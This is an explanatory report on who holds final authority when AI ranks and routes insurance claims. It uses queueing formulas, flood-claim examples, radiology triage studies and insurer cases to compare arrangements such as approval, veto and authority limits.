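# Human oversight of AI that prioritises insurance claims: who holds the final decision

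## What is being decided when AI prioritises insurance claims?

An insurance claim is a policyholder's request for payment after a loss that the policy may cover. Claims can arrive faster than an insurer's staff can handle them, especially after a flood or a storm, when thousands arrive, so some have to wait. Prioritisation means deciding the order in which staff handle the waiting claims. Many insurers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this task.

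When regulators from ten US states surveyed 194 of the larger home insurers in 2022 and 2023, the insurers were readier to use AI to sort claims than to set settlement amounts. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reported that 44 of them used AI models for triage, the first sorting of a new claim by urgency, complexity and suspected fraud. Thirty-six used AI to judge damage from images, and only two used it to set settlement amounts. Car insurers had gone further, with 50 using it for settlement amounts. The figures are old for this field, and the survey left out simpler statistical models.

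The issue for human oversight is who has final authority over how claims are sorted, meaning the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's agreement. A supervisor may formally have this power even though the software's ranking takes effect unchanged every morning.

### Claims work before AI

A claims handler, whom American insurers call an adjuster, checks what the policy covers, gathers the facts, estimates the loss and makes payments. A supervisor is responsible for a team's queue of claims and can change its order. Supervisors also oversee settlement negotiations, according to the pay guide *Property Claims Supervisor Salary*. Fraud investigators work separately from both. According to *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, a US government careers guide from 2008, the handler identifies suspected fraud and decides to refer the claim to an investigator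 in the insurer's special investigative unit.

These people all worked within authority limits, which restrict the size or type of decision an employee may make alone. My Next Move's occupational profile *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, & Investigators* lists paying claims "within designated authority level" among the job's ordinary duties. Insurers usually keep the limits confidential, but Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Adjuster Authority in Insurance Claims*, a legal blog written from the policyholder's side, puts them at a few thousand dollars for a new adjuster and $20,000 to $50,000 for an experienced one. Claims above an employee's limit go to a supervisor, a manager or a committee.

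Under California Courts' *Settlement Authority Request (SAR) Form* (2023), which covers injured workers, the outside claims administrator can settle claims up to $10,000, the member organisation up to $100,000, and a panel anything above that. A member who disagrees with a proposed settlement can refer it to the panel. Software has enforced such limits without AI. Oracle's *Administering the Employee Hierarchy* (2015), a manual for claims software, describes a system that checks a payment against the limit when an adjuster clicks the payment button, and prompts the supervisor to approve anything over it.

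These limits all govern how much the insurer pays, not who may move a claim up or down the queue. For example, a handler who needed a signature to pay $60,000 could delay work on the claim without asking anyone.

### A flooded home, from first report to payment

When a river floods a house in an English town, the insurance claim normally follows the course described in *Responding to floods* (2025), a guide for households from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body.

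When the owner reports the flood, the insurer is likely to ask whether anyone in the house is ill, disabled or elderly, or has young children, to find out who needs "priority attention". Citizens Advice's *Making an insurance claim for flood damage* tells people to volunteer these facts for the same reason. A system can turn the answers into a vulnerability flag. It can also score urgency from the same conversation, based on whether the family can sleep in the house and whether the power is on. It can score the claim for suspected fraud before any person has formed a view, for instance because the policy began a week before the flood.

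An insurer may not need the owner's account to estimate the cost of damage. In *ALTIS*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) describe software from their own firm that uses satellite radar to estimate how deep the water stood at each insured house. The software then uses that depth to estimate how much of the house's value the flood destroyed.

The insurer then assesses the claim, in a level of detail that depends mainly on the expected cost and complexity. It may skip a detailed assessment if the damage seems minor. If the damage is serious, it may appoint a loss adjuster, an outside specialist whom it pays to check the claim and oversee the restoration. It may also appoint a surveyor for a severely damaged house. The loss adjuster normally makes contact within 24 hours, though this can take longer after a major flood. If the house needs a visit, it should take place within seven days of the area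 becoming accessible.

Cleaning and stripping out should start within four weeks. Drying takes from a few weeks to several months, and repairs can't start until the drying company issues a certificate. New information, such as photographs or a surveyor's report, arrives throughout, and a system can score the claim again each time. A high fraud score can take the claim out of the queue at any stage and send it to an investigator. There may be one more check before payment. In the US federal flood programme, FEMA's *NFIP Claims Manual* (2025) places an examination stage between the adjuster's report and the payment. The English family moves back between a few weeks and a year or more after the flood.

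### Order, route and outcome

That claim involves three kinds of decision. The order decision determines when someone works on it. The route decision determines who handles it and how closely it is examined. The route may be a phone call, an adjuster's visit, a fraud investigation, or straight-through processing, in which a claim goes from report to payment with no human step. The outcome decision determines whether the insurer pays, and how much.

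The order in which claims are handled, and the route each one takes, can change the outcome even when no claim is refused. Suppose a system places a flooded house among the routine claims because the water was only ankle-deep. Even a flood that looks shallow can soak far into the fabric of a home, so the damp spreads while the claim waits for emergency work. A fortnight lost before the first visit also delays the stripping out, drying and repairs, because each stage depends on the one before it.

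Meanwhile the family is living among wet carpets. Insurers want ruined goods kept until the loss adjuster agrees to their disposal, but the ABI accepts that a household facing several days' wait may have to throw things away. It advises keeping photographs, serial numbers and a cut sample of any carpet. nidirect's *After a flood*, the Northern Ireland government's advice page, also warns that the adjuster may not come immediately when an area has had a lot of flooding. A family that takes poor photographs has less evidence to show when the adjuster arrives. By then it may be drawn to a cash settlement, perhaps for less than the house needs, which would also make it responsible for the quality of the repairs. Or it may give up on claiming for the smaller items.

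This chain is an illustration, not a measured effect. ABI members have also promised some protection at its last link, agreeing to make sure that a cash offer is satisfactory against the estimated cost of repair and to check that the customer can manage the work. The harm done by each further day of waiting, called the delay cost, is high for a family with wet walls and close to nothing for the owner of a flooded garden shed.

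A lighter route carries a similar danger if nobody checks under the floorboards for hidden damage, but it can also prevent unnecessary inspections. Vinaykumar and Kamasani cite estimates that 40 to 60% of field inspections after major floods go to properties that stayed dry or had damage too slight to exceed the deductible, the part of a loss the policyholder bears. Those visits take up time that adjusters could spend at uninhabitable houses.

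### Three kinds of system and what they show

The oldest kind of prioritisation system uses fixed rules. Somebody writes down a condition and a consequence, such as "if the house is uninhabitable and a resident is over 75, put the claim in the urgent group". Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, credit such systems with efficiency and repeatability, but note that they fail in situations outside their programming. The supervisor sees a category and can trace it to the exact rule that produced it. However, an if-then rule doesn't rank claims within a category, so if forty claims are urgent, the supervisor can't tell from the category which to handle first.

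A predictive model is trained on thousands of the insurer's closed claims, each with its facts and its eventual result, such as the final cost or a confirmed fraud. Training finds the combination of facts that best predicts the result. The model then gives each new claim a score, and sorting the claims by score ranks them. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told American regulators in August 2026 that predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags, and that claims triage is a common use, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

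ALTIS is a partial example, since it relies on standard damage curves and uses past claims to adjust them. Its severity score is the expected share of the insured value that the flood destroyed, and multiplying the score by the insured value gives the expected loss in dollars. The supervisor gets the score, a confidence figure between 0 and 1, and a tier:

- At 0.40 or above, the software recommends a visit within 48 hours.
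- From 0.15 up to 0.40, it recommends an inspection within five business days.
- Below 0.15, with confidence of at least 0.70, the claim becomes a candidate for settlement without a visit.

On the standard curve for an ordinary family house, a metre of water gives a score of about 0.35, so a house flooded to that depth goes into the five-day group. The output contains no written reason, and the closest thing to one is the estimated depth.

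Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can process and produce prose. An agent is a language model that can also take a series of steps, such as looking things up, calling other software and moving work along. Richardson and colleagues sketch an agent for claims triage that retrieves the policy, earlier claims and the handler's notes, applies the triage rules, and calls separate fraud and severity models for their scores. It then compares the result with past experience and passes uncertain cases to a person with a written rationale. The supervisor therefore sees a proposed action and an argument for it. The sketch is only an illustration, and their experiment tested underwriting (the decision whether to insure a business) on synthetic applications. Imsirovic told the regulators that agents in insurance were mostly still in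 early pilots.

Language models can also simply score claims. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a model sorted 420 workplace injury claims by severity, using medical records and adjusters' notes. The 92 claims in the "major" group, 22% of the total, accounted for 82% of the estimated reserve for costs still to emerge. The purpose was to set reserves, but insurers could use the same sorting to prioritise claims.

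A supervisor can question a written reason more easily than a bare score, but can also be persuaded by it. *InsClaimBench* (2026) gives some reason for caution, although it tested decisions on claim outcomes, not the order in which claims are handled. Six language models, including OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5.6-sol, worked through 3,780 constructed claim files. They decided correctly whether to pay in 74 to 80% of cases, compared with about 97% for claims experts on a sample. Accuracy on single policy rules reached 95%, but no model got every applicable rule right in more than 37% of the files. Some correct payment decisions involved wrong judgements along the way, so a sound recommendation can come with faulty reasoning.

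### Who decides what counts as urgent

Besides deciding the order, route and outcome of claims, somebody has to decide what "urgent" means and how much weight to give each factor. Every ranking depends on this fourth decision.

Sources differ sharply on which claims should come first. In *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, triage means identifying high-cost claims early, because handling them early can save the insurer a lot of money. For the ABI, priority goes to people who are ill, disabled or elderly, or who have young children. *AI for Better Insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a study for Australia's insurers, identifies the conflict between compensating the customer and protecting the insurer's finances as a source of bias in automated triage. It adds that awareness of vulnerability varies in claims handling.

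Three invented houses show how much turns on the definition.

| House | Insured value | Share lost | Expected loss | Household | Place by share lost | Place by dollars | Place by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $800,000 | 0.20 | $160,000 | Empty second home | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | $150,000 | 0.45 | $67,500 | Family of four | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | $200,000 | 0.10 | $20,000 | Man on home oxygen, no power | 3 | 3 | 1 |

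Each order is correct by its own definition, so testing for accuracy cannot settle which one to use. ALTIS ranks by share lost. Its output has fields for water depth, number of storeys and expected loss, but none for the people in the house. If confidence in the estimate were high enough, house C would become a candidate for settlement without a visit.

Thresholds also affect which claims get priority, though less visibly. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call a claim high-severity if the loss reaches a "configurable" sum, which they set at $5,000. In their test data from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, 9,821 of 24,563 properties (40%) reached that threshold. A $50,000 threshold would include only 2,389, just under 10%. They also suggest that an insurer can shift the boundary of the top tier to match the number of adjusters available, which would make whether a claim counts as "urgent"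 depend partly on staffing.

In a predictive model, the choice of what counts as serious can be implicit in the training data. A model trained to predict final payments uses payment as its measure of seriousness. But payments, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani concede, reflect policy limits, deductibles and exclusions as well as physical damage. An insurer pays little for a wrecked house with limited cover, so the model will tend to rank similar houses low.

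The people who make these choices often don't run the queue. Richardson and colleagues describe actuaries, the insurer's risk statisticians, as designers of triage and severity models, and Gaffney found that home insurers built most of their triage models in-house. Ralf Klein, whose company sells claims agents, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Key Decisions When Deploying AI Claims Triage* that deciding when software should hand a claim to a person is a professional judgement, and that the claims team should help to make it. If the team has no say, the supervisor can only override the system by changing the order or route it recommended. Moving house C to the top corrects that claim but leaves the weights unchanged, so the next household like it starts at the bottom again.

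## How does a system rank claims, and what does a mistake cost?

The simplest queue is first-in, first-out, in which handlers take claims in the order they arrive and nobody has to define urgency. Every claim has the same average wait, whether the flood damaged a bedroom or a shed. An insurer that ranks claims gives up this equality to shorten the waits that do the most harm. Because ranking adds no staff, other claims wait longer.

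Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides formulas for calculating who gains and who loses from a ranking, and by how much. The results here cover the order in which claims are handled, not whether they are refused. The formulas apply to any queue that meets their assumptions, but the real queue used to test them was at a hospital, not an insurer.

### The priority index

Suppose a handler has two claims waiting, one for a kitchen fire and one for a burst pipe. The fire claim needs four days' work, and each day until it is finished costs the household £200. The pipe claim needs one day's work and costs £80 a day. If the handler starts with the fire, the delay costs 4 × £200 plus 5 × £80, or £1,200. Starting with the pipe costs 1 × £80 plus 5 × £200, or £1,080. The pipe claim should go first, although it is less urgent, because it holds up the fire claim by only a day.

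The same comparison works for any two neighbouring claims, A and B. Say they cost cA and cB per day of delay and take a and b days to handle. Putting A first makes B wait a extra days, which costs cB × a. Putting B first makes A wait b extra days, which costs cA × b. So A should go first when cA × b is larger than cB × a, or equivalently, when cA/a is larger than cB/b. Swapping A and B doesn't affect when any other claim is finished, so whenever a claim with a lower ratio is directly in front of one with a higher ratio, swapping them saves money. The best order therefore runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

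A claim's delay cost per day divided by its expected handling time is the classic priority index. Queueing theorists call it the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay and μ is the rate at which a worker finishes such jobs. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) traces the rule to papers from 1956 and 1961. The rule assumes that each day of waiting adds the same cost.

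A severity score like the one ALTIS produces supplies at most the numerator of the index. The denominator, handling time, needs care in insurance because a claim is rarely one continuous job. Ordering emergency drying for a flooded house could take a handler twenty minutes and may stop much of the harm, but the file then stays open for months. A system that divided by the handling time of the whole file would rank badly damaged houses lower because their claims take longer to handle. It makes more sense to rank the next useful action on each claim.

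The system also rarely knows whether a claim is urgent. It has a probability, p, and the top half of the index becomes an average:

p × (daily cost if urgent) + (1 − p) × (daily cost if routine)

If delaying an urgent claim costs 10 units a day and delaying a routine one costs 1, a claim with a 30% chance of being urgent has an expected delay cost of 3.7 units a day. It should go ahead of a claim that is certainly routine unless it takes more than 3.7 times as long to handle.

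A system that sorts claims into predicted classes can easily skip this averaging and treat every prediction as true. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) proved that this is suboptimal in a heavily loaded queue. Their rule uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class, to work out the mix of true classes behind each prediction, and then weights the delay costs by that mix. In a simulated content moderation queue built from real online comments, the rule beat the best of 672 configurations of a much more complicated machine-learning scheduler.

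The harm a wrong label does depends on what else is in the queue. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) simulated a classifier that predicted each job's priority before one machine processed the jobs in index order. The added loss from misclassification rose strongly with the gap between high and low priorities, and also rose with the number of jobs.

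### How long flagged and unflagged claims wait

In many systems, a model flags some claims as urgent rather than computing an index for each one, and handlers take the flagged claims first. If handlers always finish one claim before starting another and work through each group in order of arrival, the average waits are those Cobham (1954) derived in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*. Virtamo gives a short derivation in the lecture notes *Priority queues*.

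Load is the share of the team's capacity that incoming claims use. Let r be the total load, r1 the load from flagged claims, and W0 the average work left on the current file when a new claim arrives.

A flagged claim waits for the file in hand and for the flagged claims already queuing. If flagged claims wait W1 on average, the number in the queue is their arrival rate times W1, a result known as Little's law. Multiplying that number by the handling time gives r1 × W1 of work ahead. So W1 = W0 + r1 × W1, which rearranges to:

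W1 = W0/(1 − r1)

An unflagged claim waits for the file in hand and for everything already in the queue. It also waits for each flagged claim that arrives later and jumps ahead of it. If its average wait is W2, then W2 = W0 + r1 × W1 + (r − r1) × W2 + r1 × W2. The first two terms add up to W1, so:

W2 = W0/((1 − r1)(1 − r))

With no flags, r1 is zero and the second formula becomes W0/(1 − r), the wait under first-in, first-out.

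A team that can close 10 claims a week and receives 9 has a load of 0.9. We can model the team as a single server, with claims arriving at random and handling times following the exponential distribution, the standard assumption in simple queueing models. The average handling time is a tenth of a week, or 0.7 days. Under this distribution, the work left on an open file also averages 0.7 days, however long ago the handler started it. The team is busy 90% of the time, so a new claim waits an average of 0.63 days for the file in progress to be finished (W0). If the team handles claims first-in, first-out, the average total wait is W0 divided by the 0.1 of the time the team is idle, or 6.3 days.

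Of every 100 claims, 10 are urgent, and the model flags 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 routine claims. Over half of the 17 flagged claims are therefore routine, and r1 is 0.17 × 0.9, or 0.153. Flagged claims wait about 0.7 days and unflagged ones about 7.4. Urgent claims wait 2.1 days on average, a third of their wait without the model.

The AI fails to flag two of the ten urgent claims. Those two wait 7.4 days, over a day longer than they would with no AI. At 9 claims a week, the team receives one such claim about every five or six weeks.

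As the load rises, the penalty for a missed claim grows quickly:

| Claims received a week | First-in, first-out | Flagged | Not flagged | Urgent, on average | Extra wait if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.3 days | 0.7 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 9.5 | 13.3 days | 0.8 | 15.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 9.8 | 34.3 days | 0.8 | 41.2 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. At 9.8 claims a week, congestion barely delays flagged claims, but a missed urgent claim waits nearly six weeks. The fifth of urgent claims that the model misses then accounts for over 90% of the total time urgent claims spend waiting. An insurer that monitored only flagged claims would see little sign of these delays.

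These are long-run averages, and a real storm can bring in more work than the team can do. Virtamo notes that once the total load reaches 1, meaning work arrives as fast as the team can do it, the queues of the lower classes grow without limit. Suppose 15 claims a week arrive for eight weeks, starting from an empty queue. The flagged claims still wait about a day, and a backlog of about 40 unflagged claims builds up. An urgent claim that the system failed to flag, arriving at the end of the eighth week, would wait about 5.4 weeks if the surge continued, compared with 4 weeks under first-in, first-out.

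The formulas treat a team of handlers as one very fast handler. If there are several handlers who all work at the same speed, and handling times follow the same exponential distribution, W0 changes but the ratios between the waits don't. The formulas also assume that each claim stays in the class it was given on arrival. If a system rescores claims, some missed ones would wait less than the table suggests.

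### What the threshold does

In the example, the average wait over all claims is 6.3 days with or without the model. *The M/G/1 priority system*, another set of lecture notes, proves the conservation law behind this result. If the order doesn't depend on how long jobs take and no job is interrupted, the average wait, weighted by load, is the same for every order. When one group waits less, another must wait more. Ranking therefore reduces harm only by moving the waiting to people whom an extra day harms less, and a wrong definition of urgency makes the wrong people wait longer.

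The added delay for routine claims can be small, though, because it is spread across so many of them. In the queue with 9 arrivals a week, the model raises their average wait from 6.3 days to 6.8.

This affects where an insurer should set the threshold for a flag. Suppose it lowers the threshold so that the model catches 95% of urgent claims but wrongly flags 30% of routine ones. The average wait for urgent claims falls from 2.1 days to 1.4, and the average for routine claims barely changes. The one urgent claim in twenty that the model misses now waits 9.4 days, because more claims are placed ahead of it. In this example, a missed urgent claim does far more harm than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, since flagging every claim would return the queue to first-in, first-out.

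### Claims the model is unsure about

A yes-or-no flag loses information by treating a claim with a 49% chance of being urgent like one with a 1% chance. In *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, Van der Zee and Theil (1961) proposed a "mixed" class between the other two for customers whom the server can't classify with certainty. A customer goes into this class when the probability of being in the first group falls within a certain interval. The interval's limits depend on arrival rates and handling times, so busy and quiet teams should set different limits. Their model has one server and two true types of customer.

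Suppose that, in the worked queue, the model can pick out 10 doubtful claims from the 83 it left unflagged, and that these include one of the two missed urgent claims. If handlers take the doubtful claims after the flagged ones and before the rest, the doubtful claims wait about a day, and the average wait for urgent claims falls from 2.1 days to 1.5. Adding all ten to the urgent group would have reduced it to 1.6 days, so most of the benefit here comes from identifying the doubtful claims, and giving them their own class adds very little. The other missed urgent claim remains at the back of the queue and waits 8.3 days.

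An insurer could go further and rank every claim individually by its probability of being urgent. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) studies two types of customer who each give an imperfect signal of their type. When costs build up at a constant daily rate, adding priority classes lowers the total cost, and ranking strictly by probability lowers it more than any fixed number of classes does.

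The result depends heavily on that constant rate. When Argon and Ziya simulated costs that grow with the square of the waiting time, strict ranking performed poorly. A two-class queue did well, as did an extension of the priority index that also counts time already waited. A likely reason is that a two-class queue handles claims within each class in order of arrival, so an old claim keeps its place, while under strict ranking every new claim with a slightly higher score passes it.

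Sorting by hand also takes time away from handling claims. Sun and colleagues modelled a single worker who can either serve a customer immediately or first find out the customer's type. They compared sorting everyone with sorting nobody and found the information most useful when the load was neither very low nor very high. The order hardly matters when the queue is short, and time spent sorting makes the queue longer when the worker is close to capacity. An AI score takes almost none of the handlers' time, which is a strong practical argument for using one after a storm, but a supervisor who rereads the files to check the scores is again spending time that could go to handling claims.

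### Evidence from radiology

Hospitals have used AI for years to reorder radiologists' queues. The software checks each new scan for one dangerous condition and moves scans that appear to show it to the front. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears these tools for sale, have modelled the effect on waiting times.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, assumed that a radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. In one case, they modelled a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes ten minutes to read a scan. One patient in ten had the disease, and the tool caught 95% of diseased patients and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. It cut the average wait for diseased patients from 40 minutes to about 4. Under the same assumptions, a diseased patient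 whom the tool misses waits about 50 minutes, counting interruptions. In a quiet clinic, the tool saved diseased patients only a few minutes on average.

That model contained only one disease, so everyone the tool did not flag was either healthy or a missed case. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) added other urgent conditions and more tools, and also modelled radiologists who finish their current scan before starting a flagged one. Their main example was one radiologist reading a queue of brain scans. Some patients had a blocked artery, and others had subdural or subarachnoid bleeding.

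A single tool that looked for blocked arteries saved time for patients with that condition but delayed patients with subdural bleeding. Adding a second tool for subdural bleeding turned that delay into a gain, and the first group lost little time. When the researchers then added patients with subarachnoid bleeding, for which there was no tool, the two tools together delayed these patients substantially. The delay was about the same whether the radiologist treated all flagged scans alike or ranked them by condition, because patients without a tool came last either way. In the simulation, the researchers had ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent than subdural bleeding, yet patients with subdural bleeding were moved ahead.

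There was one exception: when the researchers made the subdural tool less precise, it began to flag subarachnoid cases by mistake, which shortened those patients' wait instead of lengthening it. An evaluation that counted only correct flags would have shown the tool getting worse.

The man on home oxygen in house C is in the same position as the subarachnoid patients. An insurer might have one accurate model for flood depth and another for structural damage, but neither would move his claim up the queue. Each new model that promotes another kind of claim pushes his further back.

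*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 chest scans taken at one American hospital before and after it introduced an AI triage tool for blood clots in the lungs. For patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, the average fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which was not a statistically significant change. The 2023 model had predicted savings of about 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times. It correctly predicted when the tool would help, but somewhat overestimated the time saved during working hours.

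The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The researchers also discarded nearly a third of the original scans because of impossible timestamps, and they measured waiting times only for patients with the condition the tool is meant to detect. Both FDA models predict delays for other patients, but Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test this prediction for a queue with several tools.

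The reasoning about waiting times also applies to insurance, because it depends on loads and priorities rather than the type of job. The figures in minutes don't apply, because a radiologist reads a scan once, whereas a claim returns to the queue many times over several months. A claims handler also has less reason to stop halfway through a file, so the formulas that assume each file is finished before the next one starts fit better. In the brain-scan simulations at a load of 0.8, the savings and delays were about a quarter larger when radiologists interrupted their work than when they finished the current scan first.

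### Claims stuck at the back

A correctly scored claim can still wait a long time. Under strict priority, a low-ranked claim must wait until no higher-ranked claims are left, and after a storm that may take months.

Dividing by handling time can have a similar effect on long jobs. *The M/G/1 priority system* works through the extreme case, where the shortest job always goes first. At a load of 0.95, this cuts the average wait from 19 average handling times to about 5, and more than 95% of jobs have shorter waits. But a job four times the average length waits about 51 handling times, and one ten times the average length waits 373. In insurance the long jobs are often the worst losses, so a manager could report a much better average while claims for the most badly damaged houses waited longer.

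The usual remedy is to raise a claim's priority the longer it waits. Suppose that all claims take equally long to handle, that an urgent claim has an index of 10, and that a routine one starts at 1 and gains half a point a day. The routine claim would match the urgent one after 18 days. Few claims would wait that long in the queue that receives 9 claims a week, where unflagged claims wait 7.4 days on average, but many would in the queue that receives 9.8. Raising priority with waiting time also limits the harm from a missed urgent claim, because the claim moves up even if nobody corrects its score.

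Theory supports this when each further day of delay does more harm than the last, as it may when damp is spreading through a house. The index then uses the harm from the next day of delay, given how long the claim has already waited. Lee and colleagues proved that their rule, which combines this rising harm with the correction for classifier errors, comes close to minimising the total harm from delay when a single server is working near capacity.

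Some harm does not grow while a claim waits. A ruined carpet, for example, suffers no further damage in another week. Raising the priority of such claims over time would reflect a decision that nobody should wait indefinitely, and the insurer would have to choose the rate of increase openly. If the rate is too low, claims stay stuck, but if it is too high, old routine claims block new urgent ones and the queue moves back towards first-in, first-out.

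### When the training data record the wrong thing

All these calculations assume that the insurer knows how many urgent claims its model catches. The insurer measures this against labels in old files, but a label may record how the insurer treated a claim rather than what the household needed. The label "escalated to a senior handler", for example, partly reflects need, but also who phoned repeatedly, who spoke fluent English and which handler picked up the file.

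Suppose that handlers used to recognise only three quarters of urgent claims and recorded the rest as routine. A model trained on those records flags 80% of the kind of urgent claim they recognised, but only 10% of the kind they missed, the same rate as for routine claims. In the queue with 9 arrivals a week, the insurer would report an average wait of 2.0 days for urgent claims, when the true average would be 3.2 days. Households with the kind of urgent claim that handlers missed would wait 6.6 days, longer than the 6.3 days they would have waited with no AI.

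The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because the test files have the same faulty labels as the training files. Retraining can make the problem worse, because the overlooked claims move slowly through the queue, handlers close them as routine, and the next model trains on those records.

Labels based on final cost can go wrong in the opposite direction. If a system flags a wet house early and the drying crew arrives the next day, the claim may end up cheap. The next model is then trained on data that links similar houses with cheap claims, so it ranks them lower. Fraud models have a related problem, because only investigated claims can be labelled "confirmed fraud".

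A better label would describe the household's situation on the day it reported the loss, such as whether the house was habitable and whether anyone there depended on powered equipment. Old files often lack these facts, so an insurer may have to start recording them, and have people check a sample of low-ranked claims, before it can say how many urgent claims its model misses.

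## In what ways can authority be divided between supervisor and system?

An insurer that checks a sample of low-ranked claims may find that its model misses one urgent claim in five. It still has to decide who may move those claims and what happens to them when nobody reviews them. Insurers can divide this authority in at least five ways. One insurer may combine several, because order, route and outcome are separate decisions and each can have its own rule.

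### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who acts first | If nobody acts | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The supervisor orders the queue, with AI scores as information | The queue keeps its old order, usually order of arrival | The supervisor |
| Approval | The AI proposes an order, a route or a payment | The proposal waits and nothing changes | The supervisor or handler, by rejecting the proposal |
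| Veto | The AI puts its order into effect | The AI's order stands | The supervisor, by stepping in |
| Authority limit | The AI settles claims within its limit | Claims within the limit go through, and larger ones wait for a person | Staff, after the event |
| Favourable only | The AI speeds a claim up or pays it | Favourable decisions go through, and anything adverse waits for a person | Staff, after the event |

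Suppose a river floods several streets on a Sunday. Under advice, the supervisor reads the software's scores on Monday morning and sorts the queue by hand. Under approval, the software has a new order ready at seven, and handlers follow it once the supervisor accepts it. Under veto, handlers are already following the new order at seven, without waiting for approval. With an authority limit of £300, the software has also settled the claims for spoiled freezer food overnight. Under the favourable-only arrangement, it has paid the valid freezer claims and moved some claims for flooded houses up the queue, but has left every possible refusal for a handler.

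Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm. A supervisor can change a claim's rank in a second, but the claimant has still waited in the meantime. Staff can also overturn a refusal, but the family may have already given up on the claim.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. In the version that later writers usually quote, the computer suggests one action at level 4, carries it out if the person approves at level 5, and gives the person a limited time to veto it at level 6. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

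Advice corresponds roughly to levels 2 to 4, approval to level 5, and an authority limit to level 7 or above. Veto is closest to level 6, although a live ranking gives the supervisor no waiting period in which to object. The favourable-only arrangement fits no single level, because the software may make a payment on its own but can only suggest a refusal.

### What happens when nobody acts

Insurers often describe their systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes some part in the decision. The phrase can fit any of the five arrangements, so a policyholder learns little from it about what happens to a claim that no one gets round to reviewing.

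In the worked example of a queue that receives 9 claims a week, suppose the supervisor never has time to look at the ranking. If the supervisor must approve the ranking before it takes effect, handlers keep working in order of arrival, and urgent claims wait 6.3 days on average. If the same software's ranking takes effect unless the supervisor vetoes it, urgent claims wait 2.1 days. An insurer using either arrangement could truthfully tell a regulator that the supervisor has final authority over the order.

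Veto does better in this example because the model is fairly accurate and its definition of urgency is sound. Software that ranked by expected loss would put the man on home oxygen in house C near the bottom every morning, and under veto he would stay there until somebody noticed. Under approval, an equally inattentive supervisor would at least leave him in his place in order of arrival.

For outcome decisions, the effect of waiting for approval depends on what the software has proposed. If it has proposed a refusal, the household may still get its money, but if it has proposed a payment, the household goes without money that the insurer probably owes it. The favourable-only arrangement therefore sets different defaults for refusals and payments.

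When there are many claims, the default, meaning what happens if the supervisor does nothing, decides most of them. If a supervisor can examine only 30 of 300 claims, the default applies to the other 270. Small settings can change the default. If a proposal takes effect after four hours without an answer, the supervisor no longer has to approve it and can only veto it, even though job titles stay the same. Requiring a person to click before anything happens doesn't ensure that the person checks the claim first.

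### Approval and authority limits in practice

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the power. Allianz's November 2025 article *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents. One plans the work and another looks after data security. Others check the policy, look for a matching weather event, search for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. The last one writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. This arrangement is a form of approval, because the customer is not paid unless the professional acts.

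The software moves a claim from filing to that final review in under five minutes. According to the article, claims under A$500 used to take four days or more and now take a day or a few hours, so nearly all the remaining time comes at the human step or after it.

In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* described the safeguard differently. It said that experienced handlers receive the potential rejections, which sounds closer to the favourable-only arrangement. This matches the earlier account only if people also approve the payments. The March account also puts the old processing time at about seven days. The speed figures are the company's own, and in April Allianz Australia (2026) described Nemo as piloted in Australia, with the "potential" to reduce processing times.

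The same March article defines human-in-the-loop oversight as designated people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene. That veto would meet this definition. The article also reports that Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent cases to people when the system was uncertain. A customer who knew only that Allianz keeps a human in the loop could not tell whether a person would see the claim before payment.

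Both articles are mainly about payment. AI sets the order in another example, a voice assistant Allianz mentioned in January 2026 that gives priority to urgent calls for roadside help. Requiring a supervisor to approve a caller's place in the queue would be a poor fit there, since a stranded driver can't wait long.

The American insurer Lemonade uses an authority limit for many of its payments. It reported in its annual report for 2025 that it had automated roughly 55% of claims. Its claims bot, AI Jim, takes the first report of a loss 96% of the time and passes the claim to a human expert if it is "not authorized to settle" it or has identified a concern. The limit works much like a junior adjuster's, except that the software enforces its own limit and the insurer must rely on it to recognise a worrying claim.

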